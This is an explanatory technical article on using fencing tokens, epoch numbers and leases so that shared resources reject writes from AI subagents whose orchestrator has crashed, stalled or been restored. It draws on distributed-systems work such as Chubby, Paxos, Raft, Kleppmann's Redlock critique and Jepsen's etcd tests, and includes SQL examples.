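# Fencing tokens and epoch numbers for AI subagents that outlive their orchestrator

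## How a worker comes to act after its coordinator has been replaced

Fencing tokens and epoch numbers come from distributed computing, in which programs run across several machines. They let shared systems, such as databases and file servers, reject requests from a process that has been replaced. The epoch, also called a generation number or term, is a number that increases each time a new process takes charge. A fencing token is that number attached to a request, so that the receiver can tell whether the sender is still in charge. Google's internal lock service used such numbers in the mid-2000s, and the same problem has come up again in systems where AI agents start other AI agents.

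An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to read files, run commands and send requests to other services. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, carries out the tool calls, stores the session and starts other agents. When a task is large, one agent often starts others to do parts of it. That agent, together with the program that runs it, is the orchestrator, and the agents it starts are its subagents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes the orchestrator responsible for planning, assigning and combining work, and notes that its failure does more damage than that of any one worker. A run is the period in which one instance of an orchestrator is in charge, from its start or restart until another instance takes over.

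The problem arises when work has to outlive the process that assigned it, or when several workers change a shared resource. A shared resource is anything that more than one run can change, such as a database, a code branch, a task list or a payment account. Many people who use an agent will never have this problem. If a coding assistant on a laptop dies mid-conversation, the user restarts it and loses, in Jarmak's view, only some convenience.

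### Dead, slow, or restored from an old save

The simplest case is a crash. A subagent needs its orchestrator when it receives its instructions and again when it reports. In between, if it runs as a separate process or on another machine, its own harness keeps calling the model and the tools even after the orchestrator has crashed. The subagent may finish an hour later and send its report to an address that is no longer read, or to a new orchestrator that did not request it. Until it finishes, subagents from two runs can be working at the same time, even though only one orchestrator is in charge at any moment.

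An orchestrator may be replaced when it was only slow. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) lists rate limits, dropped connections and a three-day wait for human approval among the things that hold up agents in practice. (Van Dongen's employer, Restate, sells software that addresses these faults, so her account of how badly other tools handle them calls for some caution, but the list itself is not controversial.) From outside, a slow orchestrator looks the same as a dead one. For this reason, according to *FencedLock*, Hazelcast's documentation for a lock in its commercial data platform, no lock service can guarantee a single holder where the network sets no limit on delay.

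The supervising software starts a replacement while the old orchestrator is still waiting for the model's answer. When the answer arrives, the old orchestrator carries on, and two instances now act as the one in charge, a condition called split brain. Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager*, a programming tutorial, describes the basic sequence. Process A takes a lock and pauses, and the lock manager treats A as dead and grants the lock to B. A then wakes with its memory unchanged, and both processes use the resource. With orchestrators, the damage can grow after the replacement because the old instance can still start new subagents.

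The remaining case involves a single orchestrator that has lost part of its own history. Many agent frameworks save a checkpoint, a snapshot of the agent's state, at certain points in the work, and a restart loads the latest one. The restarted agent has no memory of what it did after that snapshot, although the effects remain. In van Dongen's example, a tool calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, the restart runs all three steps again because nothing recorded that the first two had succeeded. Similarly, an orchestrator that started ten research subagents after its last checkpoint restarts with no record of them and may well start ten more.

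Jarmak reproduced a version of this by killing a worker after it requested an outside change but before it recorded completion. The naive recovery path sent the request again and reported success. A guarded path sent the request once, kept the outcome marked as unresolved, and stopped until someone reconciled it. This was one local demonstration, and Jarmak derives no failure rate from it.

A restored orchestrator often keeps its name and session identifier, so neither can be used to distinguish its old subagents from its new ones. This is one reason to treat a restart as a new run with a new epoch. Lost history and split brain also occur together when software restores a checkpoint of an orchestrator that was merely slow.

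### What an expired lease establishes

Systems usually decide when to replace an orchestrator by using a lease, which is a claim on a role or task that lapses unless its holder renews it in time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the term for a way to keep copies of files consistent across a network. A workstation with a lease on a file could use its local copy without asking the server, and the server could not let anyone change the file without that workstation's approval. If the workstation was unreachable, the server waited until the lease ran out and then allowed the change. A crash therefore delayed other users only briefly, whereas a lock without an expiry date would have stayed with the crashed machine indefinitely. In the paper's model, which used measurements from a working system, a ten-second lease kept the load on the server within 5 percent of what a lease that never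 expired would have produced.

When a lease expires, the party that granted it may hand the work to someone else, but the old holder may not have stopped. According to Jarmak, a lease determines who should be doing the work now, but not whose changes a shared system should accept.

Gray and Cheriton did get more out of their leases, and it is worth seeing how. Each workstation checked its own lease before using a file, and it counted a shorter term than the server did:

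t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term at the server, t_c the term that the workstation may rely on, m_prop the time a message spends travelling, m_proc the time a machine needs to send or receive it, and ε an allowance for differences between clocks. If travel and processing together take 0.2 seconds and the clocks may differ by one second, the holder of a 60-second lease has to stop relying on it after 58.8 seconds, so that it stops before the lease expires at the server.

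Leases work as long as the clocks are accurate. Gray and Cheriton warn that if the server's clock runs fast or a workstation's runs slow, the holder can keep using a lease that has expired according to the server's clock. Their design also benefited from having one server grant the leases and store the files, so it could hold back a conflicting write. An orchestrator's lease is usually kept in one system, while the code, orders and documents are in others that have no record of the lease. Google's lock service, Chubby, had the same separation by design. Burrows (2006) explains in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* that Chubby's locks were advisory, so a client could access a file without holding its lock, even while another client held it.

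### How a stale action arises

A stale worker is a process or agent that still acts under an old epoch after a newer one has replaced it. Engineers often call it a zombie, which can be misleading because the worker may be perfectly healthy. Its actions can reach a shared resource late in several ways.

A worker may act late because it was paused. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lease on a file, reads it, prepares a change and then freezes. The lease expires, a second program takes it and writes its own version, and the first program wakes up and overwrites that version. The typical cause is garbage collection, in which a programming language's runtime halts the whole program to reclaim memory. Such halts have occasionally lasted minutes, and the database HBase once had this bug. Kleppmann also lists slow disks, too many processes competing for one processor, and an operator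 suspending the process by accident. etcd, a data store that many systems use for coordination, includes two small programs that let developers reproduce the fault. Agents also pause for other reasons, such as waiting for human approval, which can take longer than any garbage collection.

A network partition produces the same result without a pause. Machines on both sides keep running, but the orchestrator cut off from the lease service can't renew its lease, and a new run takes over. The old orchestrator's subagents can't reach the new run, but they may still edit files, run tests, and perhaps call a model. When the network heals, they send everything they have prepared, even though the new run has had the work for a while.

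The least intuitive route is a message that arrives late, because the worker that sent it may no longer exist. In Burrows's account, a lock holder sends a request and then fails. Another process acquires the lock and acts before the old request reaches the server, which may then carry it out on data that has changed in the meantime. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds, longer than many leases last.

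### Why a last check and a kill signal leave a gap

Checking the lease immediately before acting makes stale writes rarer but cannot prevent them, because the lease and the file are on different machines and no single step covers both. Kleppmann points out that a program can pause at any point, including between the check and the write. It can find the lease valid, pause, and then write after the lease has become invalid. Even a program that never pauses has no control over its request once it is on the network.

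The gap between checking a lease and acting on it is likely to be wider for agents than for the programs Kleppmann had in mind. A harness may check the lease and then start a command that runs tests for ten minutes before pushing the code. The orchestrator usually holds the lease, so the subagent would have to ask another machine about it, and the answer could be out of date by the time it arrived. A longer lease creates another problem, because the new run has to wait longer whenever the old orchestrator really is dead. Hazelcast notes that a lease with no timeout replaces the danger of two holders with the danger that the system never moves on.

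The other remedy is to kill the old worker before replacing it. Operators of paired servers have long done this under the name STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) describes a failure of this method during a network fault. Many file servers lost contact with their partners and sent the kill command so that they could take over, but the network failed to deliver some of those commands. When the connection came back, both servers in a number of pairs were set to be the active one, and they killed each other, leaving neither running. GitHub's *A Note on the Recent Outages* (2010) describes an earlier failure without a network fault, in which an overloaded server did not die quickly enough after its standby issued the kill command, and the pair ended up in split brain.

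A kill signal is a message, so it can get lost in the same conditions that make it necessary. If no confirmation comes back, the sender still can't tell whether the worker is dead or unreachable. Even a successful kill doesn't recall a request that the worker has already sent. Killing old subagents is still worthwhile because each one that stops costs nothing further and can do no new harm, but the safety of a shared resource cannot depend on it.

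### An orchestrator at epoch 7 and its replacement

Suppose an orchestrator at epoch 7 holds a 60-second lease and has three subagents at work. Subagent A is editing a code branch, subagent B is researching a question, and subagent C is placing a $500 order with a supplier when the orchestrator stops responding.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:59:58 | The supplier accepts C's order, but the reply never reaches C |
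| 10:00:00 | The epoch-7 orchestrator renews its lease for the last time |
| 10:01:00 | The lease lapses and a replacement takes charge with epoch 8 |
| 10:03 | The replacement's first write reaches the code repository |
| 10:05 | A pushes its change to the repository |
| 10:20 | B sends its report |

At 10:01 the replacement cannot determine whether its predecessor crashed, is stuck in a model call, or is cut off by a broken network link, and all three subagents are unaccounted for.

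Kleppmann suggests asking, for any lock, what would happen if it failed. In some cases the failure wastes effort, as when two machines do the same computation and the bill goes up by a few cents. In others it corrupts or loses data, or produces a wrong result that somebody acts on.

A puts the code at risk because it began from the branch as it stood before 10:00, and the replacement has written to the repository since. If A force-pushes its version, the replacement's work disappears from the branch. If A merges the replacement's work before pushing, the branch may end up with two attempts at the same change, each of which passed its tests alone.

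B seems less dangerous because it only reads. The harm is mostly duplicate work, if the new run has sent another subagent to research the same question. Discarding B's report, however, would waste more than twenty minutes of research that may be good. The report becomes dangerous if the new run has changed its plan and mistakes a late answer to an old question for the answer to its current one.

C's order was not stale, because the supplier accepted it two seconds before the last renewal, while the epoch-7 orchestrator was properly in charge. But the buyer's side has no record of the acceptance. The replacement orchestrator finds an order task without a confirmation, and C, if it is still running, is waiting for a reply that will not come. If either retries the order, the supplier may charge another $500.

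## How a new run gets a higher number

At 10:01 the replacement orchestrator needs its own number before it touches the code, the research task or the supplier's order. The number must be unique, because a resource that receives an 8 from two runs cannot distinguish them. It must also be larger than every earlier number, because the resource compares numbers to decide between runs. The record of the last number issued must survive the crash of everything the number governs. Jarmak takes this last requirement from ZooKeeper, a coordination service that keeps such records outside the processes it coordinates.

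Gaps do no harm. If a replacement obtains 8 and dies before using it, the next one can take 9.

A new epoch does not show what the previous run did. The replacement can hold epoch 8 without knowing whether the supplier accepted C's $500 order. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a paper on agents that pass work and spending limits to other agents, uses the epoch to decide whose requests count, but never as evidence that an earlier action did not happen.

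### One statement in a durable database

For a modest number of agents, in Jarmak's view, one durable database that records epochs in transactions is enough. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a single statement can hand over the lease and issue the number:

```sql
UPDATE authority
SET    epoch = epoch + 1,
       holder = 'run-9f3c',
       expires_at = now() + interval '60 seconds'
WHERE  role = 'release-orchestrator'
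  AND  expires_at < now()
RETURNING epoch;
```

An operator creates the row once, with epoch 0, and nothing ever deletes it. The database computes the new epoch from the stored one, and `RETURNING` sends back the result of that same change. If a program instead read 7 in one request and wrote 8 in another, a second program could read 7 in between, and both runs would get epoch 8.

The `WHERE` clause restricts the update to a lapsed lease. If the supervising software starts two replacements by mistake, PostgreSQL lets one update proceed and makes the other wait until the first commits. It then rechecks the condition for the second update, finds a lease with almost a minute left, and changes nothing. One replacement receives 8, and the other receives an empty result and should exit. The lease check uses only the database's clock, so it works even if the replacements' clocks are wrong.

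The `holder` value is a random identifier that each run generates when it starts. If the connection breaks after the database commits the change but before the reply arrives, the replacement can reread the row. If its own identifier is there, epoch 8 belongs to it. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* describes the same problem with a lock server that grants a lock and crashes before replying. Hazelcast's client retries the request in a way that the lock counts only once.

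A renewal changes `expires_at` but not the epoch. It should apply only if the epoch in the row still matches the renewing run's epoch. Otherwise, the old orchestrator could resume at 10:05 and extend a lease that now belongs to epoch 8.

This scheme is easy to break without noticing. If a program starts using 8 before the transaction commits and the transaction then fails, the counter stays at 7 and another run will also receive 8. If a cleanup job deletes rows whose leases have expired, the next run creates a new row and starts again from 1. The same reset can happen in data stores that delete expired entries automatically, such as Redis, if the counter is in the same entry as the lease.

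The general rule is to make the check and the grant one indivisible step. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) applies this rule to tools that change after an agent prepares a call but before the call runs. Its design checks the caller's credential and the status of the tool's epoch, then grants a lease, all in a single database transaction.

### Numbers issued by a majority

While a lone database is down, no two runs can end up with the same epoch number, but no run can get a new one, so a dead orchestrator can't be replaced. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) rejects a single deciding server for this reason. Paxos lets a group of servers agree on a value even if some of them crash.

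In Paxos, a server trying to become leader picks a number, often called a ballot. The servers draw from disjoint sets, so no two pick the same number. With three servers, the first could use 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second 2, 5, 8, and the third 3, 6, 9. If the first server has been leading with 7 and stops responding, the second picks 8 and sends it to the others. Each server that answers promises never to accept a proposal with a lower number. Once two of the three have promised, the second server can lead. The old leader may resume with 7, but it also needs two servers, and any two majorities of three share a member, so at least one server will refuse it.

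This depends on each server writing its promise to stable storage, such as a disk, before it answers, and on each would-be leader storing the highest number it has tried. Two servers can still block each other indefinitely by choosing higher and higher numbers (8, 9, 11, 12). Lamport's solution is to elect a single server to propose numbers. The election needs a timeout or randomness and can go wrong, but the numbers keep the system safe even then.

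*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, where the number is called a term. A server that has received nothing from the leader for a while adds one to its term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. No server votes for two candidates in the same term, and a candidate needs a majority, so a term has at most one leader. Every server saves its term and its vote to stable storage before it replies. Otherwise, a server could restart, vote a second time in term 8 and help elect a second leader. If two candidates split the vote, the term ends without a leader and another election begins, so the next leader after term 7 may be elected in term 9.

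ZooKeeper chooses its epochs in a similar way. A server about to become leader asks a majority of servers for the highest epoch each has accepted, picks a larger one, and waits until a majority has accepted it. ZooKeeper also gives every change a 64-bit number, with the epoch in the upper half and a counter in the lower half, so any change made under a newer leader has a larger number than every change made under an older one. Kleppmann suggests using that number as the fencing token when a program keeps its locks in ZooKeeper.

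A ballot or a term belongs to the leader of the coordination service, not to the orchestrator that uses the service. A Raft term can rise because a Raft server restarts while the orchestrator is working normally, and it can stay the same when the orchestrator crashes. Hazelcast therefore keeps a separate counter for each lock and uses Raft only to copy that counter to a majority of servers. An application gets the same protection by running the update above on a database that waits for a majority of its copies before confirming a commit.

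### Substitutes that fail

If the orchestrator keeps the epoch counter in memory, the counter resets when it restarts, and the replacement becomes epoch 1. A repository that has already received epoch 7 then rejects everything the replacement sends and continues to accept pushes from A. Saving the epoch in the orchestrator's checkpoint also fails, because an orchestrator that reloads its saved state reuses epoch 7. A new run has to request a number every time it starts and ignore any number in its saved state.

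Numbering runs by wall-clock timestamp instead of a counter makes their order depend on how well the clocks of different machines agree. Suppose a run starts at 10:01:00 on a machine whose clock is 90 seconds fast, and takes 10:02:30 as its number. It crashes at once, and its lease lapses a minute later. Another run then starts at 10:02:10 on a machine with an accurate clock, so the newer run gets the smaller number. This error is most likely when an orchestrator crashes repeatedly, because the starts are then close together.

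The blogger ezyang (2011) proposes timestamps for Paxos servers that have lost their memory in a crash. The alternative is a stored number that rises after each crash, but a synchronized clock conveniently provides rising numbers without storage. Each server sets only its own entry in a list of timestamps, so its clock only has to run ahead of its own earlier readings. A replacement orchestrator on another machine uses a different clock, which may be behind the one its predecessor used.

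Random identifiers are unique, and generating a new one after a crash doesn't require remembering the last. But they have no order, so a repository that receives a push from run 9f3c after one from run 41ab cannot tell whether 9f3c is the replacement or a leftover. Kleppmann raised this objection to Redlock, a lock algorithm for Redis that gives each holder a random value. Random identifiers are still useful alongside the epoch, as in the `holder` column above. In *DHSched* (2026), a system that assigns live video avatars to graphics processors, each worker presents both its identifier and its epoch, so a worker with the right epoch but the wrong identifier also fails the check.

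A session ID can't replace the run number either, because a restored orchestrator often keeps its old ID. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness for agents that start other agents. Its session and parent identifiers stay the same when the harness unloads a session and later recovers it, which usefully lets the recovered parent keep its place in the tree and collect its messages. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, separates an agent's lasting identity from each running instance, so the agent can restart without losing its authority. Fencing also requires the old instance to lose its authority at the moment of the restart, so each instance needs a number in addition to the agent's name. Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, does this by pairing a sender's fixed ID with an epoch that rises on each start.

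### A counter restored from backup

If the database that holds the counter fails during epoch 8, the operators might restore last night's backup, in which the counter is 5. The next three runs would then receive 6, 7 and 8, which earlier runs already had.

Suppose also that the highest epoch the code repository has received is 8, while the highest for a document store that the first epoch-8 run never touched is 7. Each rejects any request with an epoch lower than the highest it has recorded.

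| Number issued again | Code repository (has seen 8) | Document store (has seen 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Refuses the new run | Refuses the new run |
| 7 | Refuses the new run | Accepts the new run, and also leftover subagents of the first epoch 7 |
| 8 | Accepts the new run, and also leftover subagents of the first epoch 8 | Accepts both runs numbered 8 |

The refusals are inconvenient, but somebody will soon notice that a new run cannot write anything. The dangerous entries are those where everything appears to work. An operator who sees the first two runs fail and the third succeed may well conclude that the fault has cleared, just when the repository can no longer distinguish the old run from the new one.

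A failover can cause the same rollback without anyone restoring a backup. If the database copies its changes to a standby with a delay, and the main machine fails after issuing 8 but before copying that change, the standby takes over with the counter at 7 and issues 8 again.

After a restore, the operators have to raise the counter above every number that any resource has received before they let a new run start. If they can query all the resources, they continue from the highest number returned, so the next run in the example gets 9. If they cannot, they can add a million to the counter, since gaps do no harm. etcd's restore tool has an option that raises the store's own revision numbers by an amount the operator chooses. Operators can also put a restore count in front of the epoch and have resources compare it first, so that epoch 6 after one restore outranks epoch 8 before it. The restore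 count has to be stored where restoring a backup does not overwrite it.

Rewinding an agent can reset its epoch too. The harness in *L3M* (2026) rewinds an agent to an earlier turn by adding a marker to its log and never shortens the log, so an epoch recorded there would survive. But the rewind also restores files that the agent changed, so an epoch the agent had saved in an ordinary file could return to its old value.

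### What the number belongs to

The simplest choice is one number for the whole orchestrator. When a replacement orchestrator claims epoch 8, everything started under epoch 7 becomes stale. This needs only one database row, and it shuts out even subagents that the new run has no record of, including any started after the last checkpoint. But a small fault can make a lot of good work stale. If an orchestrator with 20 subagents, each three hours into its task, pauses for 61 seconds on a 60-second lease, 60 hours of agent work become stale. The new run may be able to adopt the running subagents, but their writes fail until it does.

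Jarmak attaches the epoch to the unit of work instead. An ordinary retry is a new attempt under the same epoch, and the epoch rises only when a different worker takes over the task. *DHSched* similarly keeps one number for each live session, so moving a session to another processor blocks only that session's old worker. Under this scheme, the restart at 10:01 would not affect B's research unless the new run gave the question to another worker.

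Task numbers require more bookkeeping and leave two problems. First, two attempts under one epoch both pass an epoch check, so a late result from the first can overwrite the second's. Jarmak's task records therefore check the attempt identifier as well. Second, restarting the orchestrator doesn't raise any task's number, and the old orchestrator can keep handing out tasks after its replacement has started.

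The third option is a number for each resource. In Hazelcast each lock has its own counter, so one lock could guard the code branch and another the task list. A worker that loses the branch can then keep the task list. But a subagent that changes both has to carry two unrelated numbers, and it may find halfway through that only one is still valid. A client can also lose every lock in a group after one long pause, because Hazelcast uses a single session for the whole group to track whether the client is alive.

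For long-running agents, combining orchestrator and task epochs seems best. The orchestrator's epoch covers actions that only an orchestrator takes, such as assigning tasks, and task epochs cover subagents' writes. After the restart at 10:01, the old orchestrator can no longer assign anything, while A, B and C continue under their task epochs until the new run reassigns their tasks. This works only if the database lists every task with its current worker, so that the new run can see which tasks are still in progress.

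A planned restart can give calls already admitted time to finish. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, redeploying a tool creates a new epoch, and the old one stops accepting new calls. The old epoch becomes stale only once all its admitted calls have cleared, including any whose outcome is uncertain. After a crash this could take forever, because a dead subagent's work never clears by itself.

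### Leases shorter than a model's answer

Whatever the number belongs to, the supervising software still has to decide when to treat the old instance as gone. An ordinary timeout can fit a language model badly. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that share documents, in which an agent that wants to change a document gets the exclusive right to write it, for 30 seconds by default. If the finished text has not arrived by then, the server reverts to the last saved version and frees the document for others.

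Parakhin ran this on deliberately slowed cloud machines, where the model's service took more than 20 seconds to respond under load. The server repeatedly discarded valid writes that the model was still generating. The paper gives no failure rate. It offers only rules of thumb for setting the timer, because a better answer would require the distribution of response times. Its formal verification doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that no agent crashes while holding an unsaved change.

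An orchestrator could probably lose its lease even if the service isn't slow. Parakhin's simulations use documents of 4,096 tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text. A model would have to write about 137 tokens a second to finish one in 30 seconds. If one call in a thousand outlasts the lease, an orchestrator that makes 500 calls has a chance of 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent, of losing its lease at least once while healthy. This assumes that the calls are independent, but delays from an overloaded service would tend to hit many orchestrators at once.

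Other systems allow more time. *HearthNet* (2026), which runs agents in smart homes, marks a managing agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats, with a default of 60 seconds. Marcus, a tool that runs many coding agents in parallel, gives leases of 60 to 120 seconds plus 15 to 30 seconds of grace, depending on the task's progress, according to its *Resilience and Task Recovery System* documentation. Any tool call renews the lease. Before taking a task away, Marcus also waits until the agent has been silent for more than 1.5 times its usual interval between progress updates, which is four and a half minutes for an agent that usually reports every three.

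This helps with agents that are always slow. It helps less when an agent that has reported every 25 seconds starts writing a long file, because the agent makes no tool calls while it writes and its allowance is under 40 seconds. If Marcus wrongly takes a task from such an agent, the agent's next progress report creates a new lease on the task. The documentation calls this self-healing but doesn't mention a generation number, and another agent may have the task by then. Each agent works on its own branch, which limits the damage.

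It is better for the harness to renew the lease in the background while the model generates, as Hazelcast's client does for its locks. The lease then depends on whether the harness is running, so a long answer doesn't make it expire. A separate time limit on each model call catches cases where the harness is healthy but the model never answers.

Once resources check epochs, a wrong guess about whether a run is dead wastes work and time, but the old run cannot overwrite the new one. So a supervisor that has seen the orchestrator's process exit can raise the epoch without waiting for the lease to expire. Hazelcast lets operators close a dead client's session early for the same purpose.

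An old run that resumes and finds its lease gone should not simply claim epoch 9 and continue, because every resource would accept its writes even though its plan predates the changes made in epoch 8. Hazelcast prevents the equivalent mistake with locks by returning an error when a client tries to reacquire a lock as if it still held it, but has since lost it. An orchestrator that has lost its lease should stop, or start a new run that reads the current state before it claims any work.

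## How a shared resource checks the number

Epoch 8 protects nothing until the code repository does something with it. Suppose that each harness attaches its epoch to every request as a fencing token, so the replacement's write at 10:03 carries an 8 and A's push at 10:05 carries a 7. The repository stores one extra value, the highest epoch it has accepted, and applies this rule to each request:

1. If the request's epoch is lower than the stored one, refuse the request and change nothing.
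2. Otherwise, make the requested change and store the request's epoch.

The resource has to compare the numbers and perform the write in one atomic step, so that no other request can take effect between the two. It accepts a number equal to the highest it has seen because a run usually makes many writes with the same number.

The repository had accepted work from the old run before 10:00, so the stored value is 7. At 10:03 the replacement's write arrives with an 8, and the repository makes the change and stores 8. At 10:05 A's push arrives with a 7, which is lower than 8, so the repository rejects it and the replacement's work stays on the branch. This check doesn't depend on the lease or on whether the old orchestrator crashed or hung. A's edits remain in A's working copy, where the new run can still look at them.

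If the program that hosts the code keeps its branch records in PostgreSQL, A's push could run as this transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE fence SET epoch = 7
WHERE  resource = 'code' AND epoch <= 7;
-- if no row changed: ROLLBACK and report a stale epoch
UPDATE branches SET head = 'b41c'
WHERE  name = 'checkout';
COMMIT;
```

The first statement changes nothing because the row holds an 8, so the program rolls back. When a request passes, any competing request waits for the commit, and the database then checks the condition again for the waiting request, as it does when rival replacements claim an epoch.

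Every write to the code now queues for that one row. A busy repository could have a separate row for each branch, but then the replacement's write to one branch would leave the stored epoch at 7 for all the others.

The repository also has to keep the epoch in durable storage, as Hazelcast tells services to do with the largest token they have received. If it kept the epoch only in memory and restarted at 10:04, it would accept A's push a minute later. Deleting a branch should not delete its epoch, or A could push to a new branch of the same name. Burrows writes that Chubby, Google's lock service, avoids a similar confusion by giving each file a larger instance number than any earlier file with the same name. The repository must refuse requests that carry no epoch, because otherwise old scripts that don't send one would bypass the check.

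### Why the accepted epochs never go down

Let h be the stored epoch, and let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be the epochs of the accepted requests, in the order in which they take effect. The repository accepts a request only if its epoch is at least h, and it then sets h to that epoch. A refused request leaves h alone. So each accepted epoch is at least as large as the one before it:

e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ e₃ ≤ …

Once a write numbered 8 has taken effect, no write numbered 7 can. This holds however long A pauses or the network delays its packets, and it doesn't depend on a clock. The protection starts only when the repository receives its first 8, so a push from A at 10:02 would still have gone through.

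Jepsen, a project that tests databases by injecting faults into the machines and networks they run on, describes the result of fencing as operations that are contiguous and never interleaved. It adds that fencing does not make a series of writes atomic. If A's change needs two pushes, and the repository accepts the first at 09:59 but refuses the second at 10:05, the branch is left with half a change, which the new run has to finish or undo.

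The guarantee disappears if the comparison and the write are separate steps. Suppose that the network delays the replacement's first write, so that it arrives at 10:05 together with A's push:

| Step | A's push (epoch 7) | Replacement's write (epoch 8) | Stored epoch | Branch holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 7, passes | | 7 | Old version |
| 2 | | Reads 7, passes | 7 | Old version |
| 3 | | Stores 8 and writes | 8 | Replacement's version |
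| 4 | Stores 7 and writes | | 7 | A's version |

A's push has wiped out the replacement's work. The stored epoch has also fallen back to 7, so the repository will accept anything else the old run left behind. The window between steps 1 and 4 may last only milliseconds, but it can last minutes if the hosting program scans the pushed code after comparing the numbers. This is the same mistake as checking a lease just before acting, except that the check now happens on the server.

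### Sequencers at Google

Burrows described the technique in 2006 as a small addition to an existing system. A program acquires a lock to become the master, then sends one extra integer with each write, the number of times the lock has been acquired. An if-statement added to the file server rejects any write whose count is lower than the current one. Developers at Google found this easier than making their existing servers take part in a consensus protocol.

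Chubby puts the integer, which is the lock's generation number, in a string that Burrows calls a sequencer. The string also contains the lock's name and whether the holder has exclusive or shared use. A lock holder can request a sequencer at any time and passes it to any server whose work the lock should protect. That server rejects the request if the sequencer is out of date or gives the wrong kind of access. It can check the sequencer against its own cached copy of Chubby's data or, if it doesn't stay connected to Chubby, against the most recent sequencer it has received, as in the rule above.

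Chubby limited the numbers to operations that use locks because adding them to every interaction in a large existing system would have taken too much work. Many servers still could not check them, so Chubby also provides a lock-delay, which Burrows calls imperfect. If a holder releases its lock normally, another client can take it at once. If the holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby withholds the lock from everyone for a period that the client chooses, up to one minute. This gives requests already in the network time to arrive before a new holder starts work. The one-minute limit stops a faulty client from blocking a resource for long.

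The lock-delay works much better against late packets than against late agents. In the running example, it would have delayed the replacement from 10:01 to 10:02, and A's push at 10:05 would still have landed on top of the replacement's work. A delay long enough to cover an hour of agent work would leave every crashed orchestrator without a replacement for an hour.

### Kleppmann's argument and two tests of it

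*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) gives an example in which a program gets a lock with token 33 and then pauses. The lock expires, and a second program gets it with token 34 and writes to storage. When the first program wakes and tries to write with token 33, the storage server rejects the write because it has already processed one with token 34. The article also criticizes Redlock, a Redis lock algorithm whose random values can't support this check because they have no order.

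If a failed lock would only waste effort, Kleppmann recommends a single Redis server, with a note in the code that the lock is approximate. If it would damage data, he recommends a consensus system such as ZooKeeper and fencing tokens on every access to the resource. He considers Redlock too heavyweight for the first purpose and unsafe for the second. In the example, a plain lock is enough to keep two subagents from researching B's question twice, but the code repository needs fencing tokens.

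Jepsen tested locks without fencing tokens on a five-machine cluster running etcd 3.4.3. Five processes took turns updating a set of integers under an etcd lock. Each read the set, waited about a second, and wrote it back with one more element. With two-second leases and a process pause every five seconds, about 18 percent of the updates reported as successful were lost. Jepsen chose these conditions to provoke the fault, so the figure doesn't apply to a 60-second lease. But even on a healthy cluster, with leases of one to three seconds, two processes held the same lock at once within a few minutes. This was partly due to a bug that let etcd give the lock to a waiting client whose lease had already expired. According to Jepsen's report, the fix makes double holding rarer but cannot rule it out.

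etcd also publishes Kleppmann's scenario as a pair of programs that anyone can run. One is a small store that keeps its data in memory. The other is a client that takes an etcd lock and writes to the store. The user starts client 1, which takes the lock and waits, and then revokes its lease by hand. Client 2 takes the lock and writes at once. When the user presses a key, client 1 resumes with its old number, and the store refuses the write. (The first version, from 2020, tried to produce a real pause by filling memory with 100 million objects against a one-second lease, but whether this worked depended on the machine.)

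The demonstration shows the refusal, but the store's code, as etcd's *RFC Documentation* first included it, would be a bad model for a real repository. It refuses any number that differs from the stored one, even a higher one. If client 1 had written the key once before pausing, the store would have refused client 2, the rightful holder, and kept accepting client 1. A repository built this way would refuse the replacement at 10:03 and accept A at 10:05. The code also compares and writes in separate statements, inside a web server that can handle several requests at once. Neither fault appears when one person runs the steps in the intended order.

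### The dispute over Redlock

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and Redlock and writes as antirez, replied a day later in *Is Redlock safe?* (2016). Part of the argument is about clocks. In Kleppmann's example, client 1 gets the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3. Server 3's clock then jumps forward and its copy of the lock expires early, so client 2 gets the lock from servers 3, 4 and 5, and both clients hold it. Antirez says that the servers only need to measure elapsed time at roughly the same rate, within perhaps 10 percent, and that administrators can avoid jumps by not changing the clock manually and by using software that spreads corrections over time. He accepts that Redis should switch to a clock that never jumps.

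In Kleppmann's other example, a client pauses while the servers' replies are on their way and wakes after the lock has expired. Redlock catches this by reading the clock again after collecting the replies and discarding a lock that has run out, and Kleppmann conceded in the comments that he had overlooked this check. A client can still pause after that last reading. Kleppmann and antirez agree on this, and antirez answers that every lock with an expiry time has the same weakness. So even if antirez is right about clocks, a worker can still write after its lock has expired, and the resource has to deal with that write.

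Salvatore Sanfilippo's objections to fencing tokens are more relevant to agents. He argues that a lock is most useful when the resource has no other means of control. A store that can accept a write only if its token is larger than all earlier ones is already strongly consistent, and a system that can resolve races this way hardly needs a strong lock. If it does need ordered numbers, the same store can generate one for each Redlock acquired. He thinks a random token is usually enough. The client writes its token to the resource when it starts and makes its final change only if the token is still there. He adds that people often use locks for things that can't check a token, such as an outside service or the movement of physical objects.

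antirez is largely right that a store that checks the number doesn't also need a lock. When a reader proposed doing without one, Kleppmann agreed that a lock may be overkill if the only concern is managing writes to a storage system. Jepsen likewise advises that the resource should be safe without a lock. etcd's stated reason for offering leases anyway is that they reduce the number of requests the check has to abort.

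A lease keeps two orchestrators from doing the same work. This is a modest benefit when an aborted request wastes a few milliseconds, but a large one when the request comes after three hours of agent work. If the repository's check were the only thing keeping runs apart, it would still protect the code, but two orchestrators could each spend those hours on the same task before one was refused.

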